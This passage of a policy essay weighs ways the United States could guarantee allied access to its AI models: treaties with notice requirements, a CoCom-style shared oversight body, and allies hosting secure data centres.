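A reliable guarantee against interruption would help show which of the two motives leads allies to pay for alternatives to American AI. If they stopped paying once they had the guarantee, their motive had been the risk of interruption. If they kept paying, they had probably lost faith in American leadership more generally, or had come to value their own industries.

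### What would make access credible?

A treaty could give allied governments and companies a right to use American models, require notice before any restriction, and rule out blanket bans on their citizens. Defence trade offers a partial precedent. In 2024 the United States stopped requiring licences for much of its trade in military technology with Australia and Britain, after both had aligned their export controls with American ones. Washington might therefore offer something similar to a few countries whose security it trusts.

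This would slow Washington down. If a model turned out to be dangerous, officials would want to act the same day, so they would insist on an exception for emergencies, and they regarded the situation in June as an emergency. If the United States could invoke the exception on its own judgement, allies would be in roughly the same position as before. A treaty would also need the approval of two thirds of the Senate.

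Shared oversight would give allies a say in decisions to restrict AI. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies decided together, through a committee called CoCom, which goods to keep from communist countries, and each member could block changes to the list. A similar body for AI could test new models and judge whether a restriction was justified. But the United States would have to share details of dangerous capabilities with more people, any of whom might leak them, and would sometimes have to wait for a partner to agree. A purely advisory body would be much easier for the United States to accept, but it might not protect allies' access, since Britain advised on Fable 5's safeguards and still lost access.

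Mutual supply dependence relies least on promises, because a country that makes something American laboratories need can respond to a cut-off by withholding its own supplies. Forethought suggests that middle powers could also host secure data centres for the American companies in return for guaranteed access. The companies might welcome this, since it would give them more leverage over their own government. Washington would have more to worry about, since a foreign host could seize the hardware and spies might find it easier to steal a model there. It would also have to accept a vulnerability to supply cut-offs that it could otherwise reduce by making more chips at home. Few countries have enough to offer, so the rest would still need a treaty or a vote.

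Under Ikenberry's lock-in argument, the United States has the most reason to make such an offer if its lead is temporary. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes American leadership as a narrow and probably shrinking window in which to shape how AI spreads. An administration that expects its lead to grow will think it has the least to lose by withholding the offer, even though allies will need it most in that case.

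Even a concession as small as a rule requiring 30 days' notice would have spared allies the June controls, which Washington lifted after 18 days.
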